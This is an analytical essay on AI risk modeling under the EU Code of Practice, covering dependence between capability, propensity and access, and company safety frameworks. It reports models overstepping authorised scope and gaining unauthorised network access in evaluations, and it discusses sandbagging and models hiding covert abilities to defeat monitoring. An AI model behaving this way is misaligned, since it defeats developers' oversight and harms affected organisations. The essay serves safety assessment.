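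The Code also doesn't assign these effects to a particular person. It divides responsibility by function into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Risk owners may include a head of research, who could end up responsible for the weights, and a head of product, who could end up responsible for the tools. The executive in charge of support and monitoring is better placed to look at both, since that role includes conducting risk assessments and must be separate from research and product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says that the measure defining these functions needs more clarification than the Code's other two measures on responsibility, and offers a detailed checklist for it.

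The AI Office's work in 2026 has also put more weight on evidence from real use, where capabilities, propensities and affordances act together. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the office told signatories at a July meeting that analysis of how people use a model can inform several steps of the risk assessment. Such evidence can show that an agent leaks contracts after it gets a mail tool, but it may not show whether the tool changed the agent's propensity to leak them or only gave it a way to do so.

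Outside evaluators might be able to investigate that if they have enough access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November, announces a workshop for January 2027 on giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's models, systems and staff. One question for the workshop is whether that access should include internal deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records.

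## What dependence between the categories does to a risk estimate

The Code calls for providers to use "state of the art" methods when they model how a systemic risk could lead to harm, but it doesn't define those methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus among researchers on which methods qualify. Most methods published so far break a scenario into steps and give each step a probability. How to combine these probabilities depends on whether the steps affect one another, and capabilities, propensities and affordances often do.

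### Multiplying along a chain

For the office agent to leak a contract by email, it has to have a mail tool, attempt a leak and succeed. The probability that all three happen is

p(tool) × p(attempt | tool) × p(success | attempt, tool)

where the bar means "given". This formula is always true, because each probability takes account of the steps before it. Its three terms also look like the three categories: an affordance, a propensity and a capability. A provider might therefore ask three teams for one number each and multiply the results. But a team that averages over all sessions measures p(attempt), not p(attempt | tool). The two are equal only if attempts are independent of the tool, meaning that the agent is just as likely to attempt a leak with the tool as without it.

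An invented example shows how much dependence between the categories can matter. Customers use a model in 100,000 sessions, and 10% of them have a network tool that the model needs for a certain harmful act.

| Sessions | Number | Attempts | Harmful successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 100 (half of attempts) |
| Without the tool | 90,000 | 180 (0.2%) | 0 |
| All | 100,000 | 380 (0.38%) | 100 |

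Suppose one team reports the average attempt rate, 0.38%. A second team tells the model to carry out the act in a representative sample of sessions. The model succeeds in half of the sessions with the tool and in none of the others, so the team reports a success rate of 5%. Multiplying the two averages gives 100,000 × 0.0038 × 0.05, or 19 harmful successes, less than a fifth of the true number. If the analyst also multiplies by 10%, the share of sessions with the tool, the estimate falls to 1.9. This counts access twice, because the 5% success rate already accounts for the sessions that lack the tool.

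The correct calculation uses the rates for sessions with the tool: 100,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 100.

The estimate of 19 would be right if the model attempted the act in 0.38% of sessions both with and without the tool. The other 81 successes occur because the model makes most of its attempts in the few sessions where it can succeed. Dependence can also make an estimate too high. If the attempt rates were reversed, 0.2% with the tool and 2% without, there would be 10 harmful successes, but multiplying the averages would give 91. So an analyst can't correct for dependence by always raising the estimate.

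Separating the sessions by access may not be enough either. Suppose half the customers with the tool monitor their outgoing traffic and half don't. When told to act, the model succeeds in 10% of the monitored sessions and 90% of the unmonitored ones, which still averages 50%. If it makes unprompted attempts in 0.5% of the monitored sessions and 3.5% of the others, the average attempt rate is still 2%, but the number of harmful successes is now 160. The analyst has to separate the sessions by every factor that affects both attempts and success, and may not know all of them.

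An analyst who knows nothing about the dependence can still set an upper limit. There can't be more harmful successes than attempts, so the average attempt rate alone limits the number of successes to 380. This limit is safe but imprecise, since the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 380. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls better quantitative risk assessment an important open area of research, partly because it would reduce the need for large safety margins.

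### Models that can't do the harm

The analyst can ignore dependence if a model can't cause the harm under any realistic set-up. The last term in the chain is then zero, and so is the whole product, no matter how often the model attempts the act or whether it makes more attempts when it has tools. This is the inability argument, the simplest use of capability as an upper bound on risk.

The argument also works if success is merely very unlikely. If an older model, with the network tool and the best prompts anyone can find, succeeds once in a million attempts, the expected number of successes in the 10,000 sessions with the tool is at most 0.01.

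Developers can set out such an argument in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe a template by Goemans and colleagues (2024) for inability arguments about cyber-attacks. The template divides the claim into scenarios with specific attackers, methods and targets. Touzet and colleagues also caution that safety cases often replace an untestable claim with a related one that can be tested. For example, "the model can't break into a company network" might become "the model failed these 40 exercises with these tools". The second claim supports the first only if the exercises are representative, the tools are good enough and, as with any capability ceiling, the model performed as well as it could.

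As models improve, the limit rises quickly. If the success rate with the tool rises from one in a million to 1%, the limit for the 10,000 sessions rises from 0.01 to 100 harmful successes. At 50%, the limit is 5,000, although the model in the example causes only 100. A provider that considers 5,000 unacceptable then has to rely on the model's propensities or on safeguards, as with the capable office agent.

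A new tool can have the same effect without any change in the model, since a finding that the model can't do a task without the tool no longer applies once customers connect it. The propensity estimate could also stop applying. If the provider gives the tool to all customers, and the new users' sessions resemble those that already had it, harmful successes rise from 100 to 1,000. An analyst who updates the success rate to 50% but keeps the old average attempt rate of 0.38% would predict only 190.

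Sharkey and colleagues suggest widening access gradually. Trusted researchers would get a system first and estimate its absolute capabilities before it gets large affordances, and each later stage would be audited before it begins. This would probably catch a change like the one in the example, if the researchers test with the tools later users will have. It helps less if a model can gain access nobody meant to give it, or if someone steals the weights and connects the model to whatever tools they like. In those cases, the "realistic set-ups" have to include ones nobody has built yet.

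### How SaferAI estimates cyber risk

Among the most detailed published methods is one from the non-profit SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as the frequency of the events that start a scenario, times the probability that the whole scenario follows, times the resulting harm. For a cyber-attack, this becomes

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × p(success) × damage per success

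*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The paper first estimates each factor without AI, mostly from past incidents and statistics, and then considers how AI changes it.

The AI's score on one of two benchmarks represents its capability. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench of 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. The experts consider a task from one of these, assume it is the hardest that an AI can reliably solve, and estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group with that AI would be to get into a company's systems. They estimate the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage in the same way, so capability affects every factor in the formula. The formula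 doesn't include the AI's propensities. The attackers are people, and the experts account for their inclination to attack when estimating the number of attackers and attempts.

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons and gave a second set of estimates. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

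A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the estimates by repeatedly drawing a value for every factor from the range an expert gave, calculating the damage, and collecting the results into a distribution. Each round takes all its values from a single expert, which preserves some of the dependence. Suppose one expert expects 100 attackers with a 1% chance of success each, and another expects 500 attackers with a 5% chance. The first expects 1 successful attack and the second 25, an average of 13. Averaging each factor separately would give 300 attackers with a 3% chance, or 9 successful attacks, because it ignores that the expert who expects more attackers also expects each one to be more likely to succeed.

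Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper that they don't model the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success. Even a single expert might think that more people will attempt an attack if AI turns out to be especially useful for it. The paper mentions copulas, mathematical functions that let variables rise and fall together without specifying a cause, but leaves them out for simplicity.

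In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. The size of the increase is much less certain. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, which seems right.

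### Other ways to handle dependence

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) use a shorter chain in their adaptation of risk assessment from industries such as nuclear power, which Touzet and colleagues summarise as

p(harmful scenario) = p(capability exists) × p(misused | exists) × p(harm | misused)

Each term is conditional on the previous one, which avoids the mistake of multiplying unrelated averages. But affordances have no term of their own. An analyst could consider a missing network tool when judging whether the capability exists, how likely misuse is, or how likely misuse is to cause harm. If two people estimate different terms and both lower their figures because few sessions have the tool, they count access twice, as in the estimate of 1.9.

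Wisakanto and colleagues report likelihood in bands that span orders of magnitude, so some errors matter less. If the correct figure is 100, an estimate of 19 may fall in the same band or the next one, but an estimate of 1.9 is more likely to fall in the wrong band.

A Bayesian network represents dependence more explicitly. It is a diagram in which each variable is a point with a table of conditional probabilities, and arrows show which variables directly affect others. For the worked example, an analyst would draw arrows from the tool to both attempts and success, and from attempts to success. The table for attempts would contain 2% and 0.2% rather than the average. SaferAI's cyber models are fairly simple networks of this kind. Jackson and colleagues compare them with a proposal by some of the same authors for networks that would cover attackers, defences and AI capabilities together and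 estimate whether the risk exceeds a set threshold.

The difficulty is the number of probabilities. If ten yes-or-no variables affect whether a model makes an attempt, a full table needs 2^10, or 1,024, attempt rates. Testers would struggle to measure most of them, and experts would have little basis for guessing them. Standard networks also can't contain loops. If having a mail tool makes an agent more likely to attempt a leak, and some of its attempts give it access to more tools, the analyst has to draw separate points for each moment, which requires still more probabilities.

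According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". Abilities tend to improve together, so an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. But five inputs have 10 possible pairwise links, and ten inputs have 45. If nobody knows how strong the links are, adding them may introduce more uncertainty than it removes. Jackson and colleagues therefore see a strong practical case for risk models with few inputs. In the worked example, the whole error comes from omitting the link between the tool and attempts, so a small risk model that includes that link would be better than a large one without it.

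### One mistake that affects every step

Some dependence comes from how models are tested. If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or if the model underperforms on purpose, every capability input is too low at once. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues warn that including this possibility would create a "massive common cause of underestimation" across all their risk models. They expect the estimated probability of under-elicitation to matter more than any other input. Their current results assume that the evaluations are accurate.

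Suppose an attack has ten steps, and an analyst thinks there is an even chance that an AI hid some of its ability in tests. If the tests are accurate, attackers who use the AI succeed at each step 50% of the time. If it was hiding ability, they succeed 90% of the time. The average is 70% per step, and 0.7^10 gives a 2.8% chance that the whole attack succeeds. But the AI either hid its ability or it didn't, and that affects all ten steps. The right calculation is

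0.5 × 0.5^10 + 0.5 × 0.9^10 ≈ 17%

Almost all of this comes from the case where the tests were wrong. The simple calculation gives about a sixth of the correct figure, even though its estimate for each step is a fair average. Uncertainty about one propensity, the tendency to underperform in tests, makes all the capability inputs depend on one another.

SaferAI's chain only partly protects against this. For each step, the experts estimate the chance of success given the benchmark score and success at the previous step. Conditioning on the score captures much of the dependence between steps when the score is accurate, but here the analyst doubts that it is. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues argue that the experts need to consider only the previous step because the attack fails if any step fails. This doesn't quite follow, because success at nine steps is much better evidence than success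 at one that the AI is stronger than it seemed. Conditioning each step only on the one before it would give 5.7% in this example. The shortcut is exact if the experts take "the previous step succeeded" to mean that every earlier step succeeded too, so the wording of the question could make a considerable difference.

### When a person supplies the intention

A criminal can use a model to plan an attack even if the model has no inclination to harm anyone. In this case, the model's propensities matter mainly because it may refuse to help. SaferAI's cyber risk models leave out refusal by assuming that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they bypass the safeguards or use a modified open-weight model. This in effect sets the probability that the AI cooperates to 1. The assumption is cautious, and it means the analyst doesn't have to measure a propensity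 that attackers will try to change.

But a provider that wants to show how much its safeguards reduce the risk has to put refusal back into the chain, and then dependence returns. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people each try once to misuse a model:

| Users | Number | Get past refusals | Would succeed with the model's help | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 900 | 5% | 1% | 0.45 |
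| Experts | 100 | 80% | 30% | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 12.5% | 3.9% | about 24 |

Multiplying the overall averages gives 1,000 × 0.125 × 0.039, or about 5 successful attacks. The real number is about five times as high because the people who can get past refusals are mostly the ones who can carry out an attack. Without the safeguard, there would be 39 × 0.8, or about 31, successful attacks. The safeguard therefore prevents only about 22% of them, even though the model refuses or deflects 87.5% of the 1,000 users.

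The factor of 0.8 assumes that if the model never refused, users would have no reason to disguise their requests, and the provider's monitoring would catch a fifth of the attacks. With no monitoring, 39 attacks would succeed if the model never refused, and refusals would prevent about 37% of them. On either assumption, the refusal rate greatly overstates how much protection refusals provide.

### When the model acts on its own

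If the danger comes from the model's own conduct, no attacker supplies the intention. The frequency of attempts then depends on the model's propensity and on how many sessions it runs in, so the analyst can't set the propensity to 1 without greatly overestimating the risk from a capable model. The analyst also lacks a historical baseline for loss of control, as Murray and colleagues note in the methodology paper. For cyber-attacks, SaferAI can start from the attacks that occurred before AI.

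They still believe their method can cover loss of control, because these scenarios also involve an actor, a series of steps and measurable harm. The structural comparison is reasonable, but they have tested the method in depth only on cyber-attacks. For the office agent, the equivalent of "attackers × attempts per attacker" would be the number of tasks times the rate of attempted leaks in each kind of task. Police records and surveys give at least a rough count of criminals, but a rate of attempted leaks measured in a contrived test may be a much poorer guide to ordinary office work.

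Stix and colleagues describe loss of control in two stages, without estimating probabilities. In the first, a "state of vulnerability", AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control. In the second, a catalyst triggers the loss of control, either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They think society will probably reach the first stage, and that malfunctions might still occur even if researchers solved alignment, so a low propensity for deliberate harm would not rule out the risk. Both catalysts could count as propensities under the Code, which lists unreliability as one.

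An analyst who wanted to put numbers on this account could write

p(loss of control) = p(vulnerable) × p(catalyst | vulnerable)

The second term must describe systems that already have dangerous abilities and access, and these may behave differently from the systems researchers can test today. A misaligned system might also seek more access, so that the catalyst helps to create the vulnerability. Multiplying separate averages would then give too low an estimate. On the other hand, people may give wide permissions only to systems that have behaved well in tests. Misbehaviour would then be rarer where access is greatest, and the estimate would be too high. Measuring access and propensities separately cannot show which effect is stronger.

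The event being estimated also needs a definition. Stix and colleagues point out that the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, defines loss of control as having no clear way to regain it, while the Code's definition doesn't necessarily imply this. Two analysts could agree completely about a model and still give very different probabilities, because one counts it as loss of control when an agent evades its operators for a day and the other doesn't.

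There are too few past events to check such estimates against outcomes. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models with different assumptions and looking for conclusions that hold in all of them, even if the totals differ. In the worked example, an analyst who estimates 19 harmful successes and one who estimates 100 would agree that removing the network tool reduces the risk more than halving the attempt rate, because it reduces the number to zero instead of halving it. But if the provider had decided to accept no more than 50 harmful successes, the first analyst would approve the release and the second would not.

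## How developers use the categories in risk decisions

The large AI developers' published frameworks describe levels of danger in words and call for stronger safeguards at each level. The developers rarely decide on a release by comparing an expected number of harmful events with a limit. Most of the levels depend on capability. The companies differ more in how they treat a model's tendencies and its access to tools. These can count towards the level or only towards the argument that the safeguards are good enough.

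### Five company frameworks

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July, ending with version 3.4. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* all had new editions in 2025. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in. Meta applied its 2025 framework in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The table compares these editions.

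| Company | What the thresholds describe | Where propensities come in | Where tools and access come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Abilities; for misalignment, also access and reliance | Evidence that a system is safe | Thresholds and safeguards |
| OpenAI | Abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Safeguards | Some thresholds assume tools; limits on access are safeguards |
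| Google DeepMind | Abilities, including the ability to get around oversight | Mostly outside the thresholds | Safeguards |
| Meta | Abilities needed for particular attacks | Separate tests with no threshold | Safeguards |
| xAI | Rates of lying and of answering restricted requests | The release criteria themselves | Safeguards |

Google DeepMind's levels for misalignment describe whether a model understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, to undermine human control. A model can reach them without being inclined to undermine control, so the company can apply them without measuring propensity. xAI, by contrast, made release conditional on a propensity. Its model must lie in fewer than half of the examples in MASK, the honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues, and answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests.

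Anthropic has four "capability or usage" thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons and define a model's ability relative to particular users. The lower one applies if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, and the higher one if it could replace a scarce specialist on a well-funded team.

A model crosses a third threshold, for automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The company would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. The second test measures an effect rather than an ability, and the effect depends partly on how much computing power and freedom the company gives its models.

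The fourth threshold, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, combines capabilities and affordances most explicitly. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. It leaves out propensity, because it depends on whether such a system could carry out serious sabotage "if directed toward this goal". Even a well-behaved model could therefore cross the threshold when its developer gives it more access. The developer would consider the model's good behaviour only afterwards, as evidence that it can use the model safely.

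As with the Code's risk tiers, leaving propensity out of a threshold is the cautious choice, but changes in propensity may then get less scrutiny. For publicly released models, Anthropic commits to an extra risk analysis between its regular reports only when a model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. That analysis covers propensities too, but if a new model had the same capabilities and worse propensities, Anthropic could leave it until the next regular report, which is due every three to six months.

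A model can also cross a threshold while the risk is low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is about how much a model speeds up research, while the risk also depends on what the model and its users do with that ability.

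### Meta's tests of Code World Model

Code World Model (CWM) is a fairly small open-weight model for programming, with 32 billion parameters. Before releasing it, Meta tested its abilities in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology, then separately tested one propensity, honesty. Meta compared CWM with three open models from 2025. The table shows some of the results. CWM's honesty scores are based only on its final answers.

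| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking exercises solved | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Practice machines fully compromised | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Meta's own software exploitation tasks | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
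| Honesty, all examples | 52.6% | 53.5% | 52.0% | 88.7% |
| Honesty, only where the model's belief is known | 44.8% | 49.8% | 48.4% | 87.3% |

Meta tried several system prompts for each capability area and reported the best result. It gave each model ten attempts at every hacking exercise and counted the exercise as solved if any attempt succeeded, since an attacker can also try repeatedly. It concluded that CWM's capabilities were generally at or below those of the other open models, so releasing it was unlikely to add much to the existing risk.

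That conclusion is about added risk and doesn't depend on CWM being weak in absolute terms. CWM scored slightly above human experts, who got 22.0% on the virology test, but someone who wanted a model's help with virology could already download gpt-oss, which scored much higher. The argument is reasonable, but it could also justify a long series of releases that each add little to whatever is already public.

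One weakness of Meta's assessment is that the company didn't retrain CWM for harmful tasks, because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. OpenAI made the opposite assumption when it trained gpt-oss as a well-funded attacker might. Meta also gave the models only a command line and Python in the hacking exercises, and acknowledged that better scaffolding might bring out more ability. The comparison between the four models may still hold because they all had the same limits, but it would fail if CWM, which Meta built for programming, gained more than the others from further training or better tools.

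Propensity also affected the capability scores. Meta observed that gpt-oss sometimes described how to solve a hacking exercise without taking the steps, which it called a "soft refusal". This may partly explain why gpt-oss solved none of the hard exercises in Cybench. If so, the comparison underestimates what people can already do with gpt-oss and makes CWM look more dangerous relative to gpt-oss than it is. Soft refusals by CWM would bias the comparison in the other direction.

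### What the honesty result contributed

For the propensity test, Meta used 1,000 examples from MASK and counted refusals and evasive answers as honest. It calculated two scores, which differ in how they treat examples where Meta couldn't determine what the model believed. The first counts any answer to these as honest, and the second excludes them. CWM lied in 47.4% of all examples and in 55.2% of those with a known belief, so Meta could determine its belief in about 86% of examples. For Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder, the figure is about 93%.

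This is a real case of a model's ability affecting its honesty score. CWM looks slightly more honest than Qwen3-Coder across all examples, but less honest where both models' beliefs are known. CWM probably knew less or answered less consistently, which gave it fewer chances to lie. Under a limit like xAI's, set at 50%, CWM would pass with its lying rate across all examples (47.4%) but fail with its rate where its beliefs are known (55.2%). Meta based its discussion on the second rate, which better measures a tendency to lie.

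The result also depended on whether users could see the model's reasoning. When Meta counted CWM's visible reasoning as part of the answer, the second score rose from 44.8% to 55.5%, because the reasoning often included knowledge that the final answer contradicted. The score for final answers rose to about 57% when a system prompt told the model to state its true knowledge and discuss conflicts before answering.

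Meta rated CWM as a "moderate" risk in the catastrophic areas its framework covers, which are cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta doesn't say that the honesty result affected this rating, and it gives no honesty score that would have changed the rating or prevented the release. It also tested for power-seeking and resistance to correction and found nothing concerning, but withheld the results because it considered the research too immature to interpret. Meta's report therefore separates capability from propensity mostly by leaving propensity out of the decision.

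This may have been harmless for CWM. If a model can't compromise any of ten practice machines, its tendency to lie in a conversation probably has little effect on whether it will enable a major cyber-attack. The same method would be harder to defend for a model that could carry out such an attack by itself.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. The misalignment section covers the risk that a model with powerful affordances inside an organisation will use them to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic considers eight ways this could lead to catastrophe, such as the model sabotaging safety research, corrupting the training of later models, or copying itself to outside computers.

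The argument consists of eight claims:

| Claim | What Anthropic claims | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Ability |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Inclination |
| 3 | Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely | Inclination |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular contexts is low | Inclination and ability |
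| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Opportunity |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Opportunity |
| 7 | The eight pathways cover the threats well enough | All three |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately is low | People's ability and motives |

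The third column simplifies the claims, since several rest on more than one kind of evidence. Claim 4, for instance, rests partly on the view that current models aren't capable enough to get right everything a catastrophe would require. Claim 5 depends on both how many attempts a model makes and what the safeguards can detect.

The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* sets out how the claims fit together. Anthropic adds up the expected harm from three kinds of misalignment: known, unknown but pervasive (affecting behaviour across a wide range of inputs), and unknown but confined to particular contexts. It treats each as a product of three factors, which are roughly

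p(misalignment exists) × harm if nothing stops it × p(safeguards fail)

For known misalignment, the first factor is high because Anthropic has seen examples. The other two factors, which Claims 2 and 5 address, therefore have to keep the product low. Anthropic believes the known problems come from models trying too hard to do well at a task and would not cause a catastrophe. It acknowledged that sandbagging is hard to detect and that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

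Anthropic's assessment of the risk from pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on Claim 3, because the report doesn't estimate how much harm such misalignment would do and Anthropic places only modest trust in the safeguards under Claim 6. Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four kinds of evidence. First, earlier models with similar training showed no such misalignment. Second, models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned showed detectable signs of it. Third, severe misbehaviour would be unlikely to appear in use if it had never appeared in training. Fourth, the company's alignment tests gave problems many opportunities to appear. Anthropic became less confident in the second point after the Hugging Face incident.

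Claim 1 doesn't correspond to any of the factors, but much of the argument would fail without it. Covert capabilities are abilities to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control a model. The absence of observed misbehaviour is good evidence that a model isn't misaligned if it lacks these capabilities, but a model that has them could be hiding its misbehaviour. Without Claim 1, Claims 2, 3 and 4 would lose much of their support, as would the parts of Claim 5 that depend on detecting misbehaviour as it happens.

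An invented example shows how much Claim 1 matters for Claim 5. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many of these would happen where monitoring covers them, and that staff would then detect and deal with at least one. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of detection and a model makes ten independent attempts. The chance that all ten escape detection is 0.7^10, or about 3%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the model is good at hiding, which would reduce detection to 1% per attempt. The chance that all ten escape becomes

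0.9 × 0.7^10 + 0.1 × 0.99^10 ≈ 12%

Nearly four-fifths of that comes from the case where the model is good at hiding. More attempts help very little there, because the same ability hides every attempt.

Claim 1 is difficult to establish for a related reason. A model with strong covert capabilities might hide them during the tests meant to find them. Anthropic can partly avoid this by testing simpler skills that covert action requires. In its April update on Claude Mythos Preview, it examined opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action. A model that is poor at all of these would struggle to deceive its developer for long. But poor results show that a model lacks these skills only if it wasn't deliberately failing, which is a claim about propensity. The first limitation listed in the August report is that the model's covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

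The inability part of the argument also had to change as models improved. Anthropic's February *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claimed that the model couldn't undermine the company's alignment assessment, partly because it had limited reliability on complex tasks. That evidence gets weaker as models become more reliable. A claim that models lack covert abilities can remain true if they become better at programming without becoming better at concealment, though it may be hard to improve one without the other.

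Outside review of this part of the report has been limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions and they didn't change their conclusions. Reviewers who rely only on the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it presents, but not whether Anthropic overlooked evidence elsewhere.

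### OpenAI's two decisions about Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI made two release decisions based on different categories. One concerned GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI named on 1 September as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, as *Path to Astra* explains. OpenAI began the release two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyber-attacks, and according to Axios, only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI therefore responded to a finding about capability by restricting who could use that capability.

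Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Overstepping scope is mainly a propensity, though a model could also do it because it misunderstands its limits. The earlier Astra had stayed within scope in every case of the test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident. The tests may have differed, but good behaviour in one version is still not strong evidence about the next.

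The difference between the decisions makes some sense. If the danger comes from users who want to attack someone, a company can reduce it by choosing its users and refusing certain requests. Choosing users helps less when the danger is a model exceeding its authority, because the model may do so for a trustworthy customer with an ordinary task. OpenAI could instead have released GPT-6.1 with fewer tools, but people want to use the model as an agent, so this would have removed much of its value.

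The thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework describe what a model can do, so the second decision doesn't follow from them. It fits better with the framework's requirement for adequate safeguards, which can include evidence of alignment. For a model with Critical capabilities, a tendency to overstep could count as a lack of adequate safeguards. So a company can treat propensity as decisive even when its thresholds cover only capabilities.

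### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

A safety case can argue that a model cannot cause a certain harm, that it would not, or that something would prevent it. Anthropic mentions all three in its recommendations for misaligned systems. It expects developers to rely heavily on limited capability at first, and later to combine capability tests with evidence about propensity, restrictions and monitoring. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy required certain safeguards at each level of capability, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place. The current version instead recommends that frontier developers make a strong argument for safety, which they could build from any combination of the three approaches. Anthropic promises to meet this standard only in some circumstances, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence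 that no competitor will soon have one.

The firm could make any of these arguments about its office agent. It could show that the agent fails to send a contract to the wrong client even when it has good tools and is told to. It could show that the agent can do this but almost never tries to in ordinary work. Or it could have a person check every outgoing email. Because these arguments fail for different reasons, the firm can keep some protection when one turns out to be wrong.

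They are not fully independent, though. Evidence that the agent would not leak a contract is convincing only if the agent couldn't have recognised the test and hidden its tendencies. The check on outgoing email works only if the agent can't disguise a leak or find another way to send it. Both arguments therefore include a limited claim about what the agent cannot do. This explains why Anthropic's Claim 1 affects so much of its case, even though the company no longer makes the general argument that its models are too weak to be dangerous.

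Arguments from prevention also require that the safeguards are running. In the same August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its biological weapons filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Tests of the filters would not have revealed this gap, so a developer needs records of where each safeguard applies as well as evidence that it works.

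### Whether each category has its own remedy

One defence of the three categories is that each points to a different remedy, such as guarding the weights, retraining the model or removing tools. The objection is that most remedies affect more than one category:

| Remedy | Intended effect | Other possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Fewer attempts at harmful tasks | Lower scores on capability tests, although the ability remains |
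| Removing tools | Less access | The agent can do less, and may look for other routes |
| Further training on a skill | Greater ability | New habits, such as cheating to earn the reward |
| Instructions to reason honestly | Fewer lies | Worse performance on other tasks |
| Monitoring | Fewer chances to do harm unnoticed | Better behaviour only where the model expects monitoring |

Meta encountered this problem with an honesty prompt that made CWM more honest by about 12 percentage points. Meta didn't know how the prompt affected the model's general abilities. It recommended checking for losses elsewhere and considering whether to build the same reasoning into training instead.

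The objection is a good reason for a developer to repeat all its tests after applying a remedy, including those for the categories it didn't mean to change. But the categories can still help the developer choose the remedy. Similarly, doctors need to know that a patient has high blood pressure to choose the right medicine, even though that medicine can also affect the kidneys.

The categories also help predict how long a remedy will last. Someone who steals a model's weights can connect new tools and probably train away the refusals, so the only remaining protection is the limits of the model's abilities. The same is true when a company publishes the weights, as Meta did with CWM. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can rely more on restricted access and trained behaviour. Two models with equally low risk today may therefore pose very different risks if their weights are stolen.

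Deciding whether a capability, propensity or affordance caused an incident can be contentious, however. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The search found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

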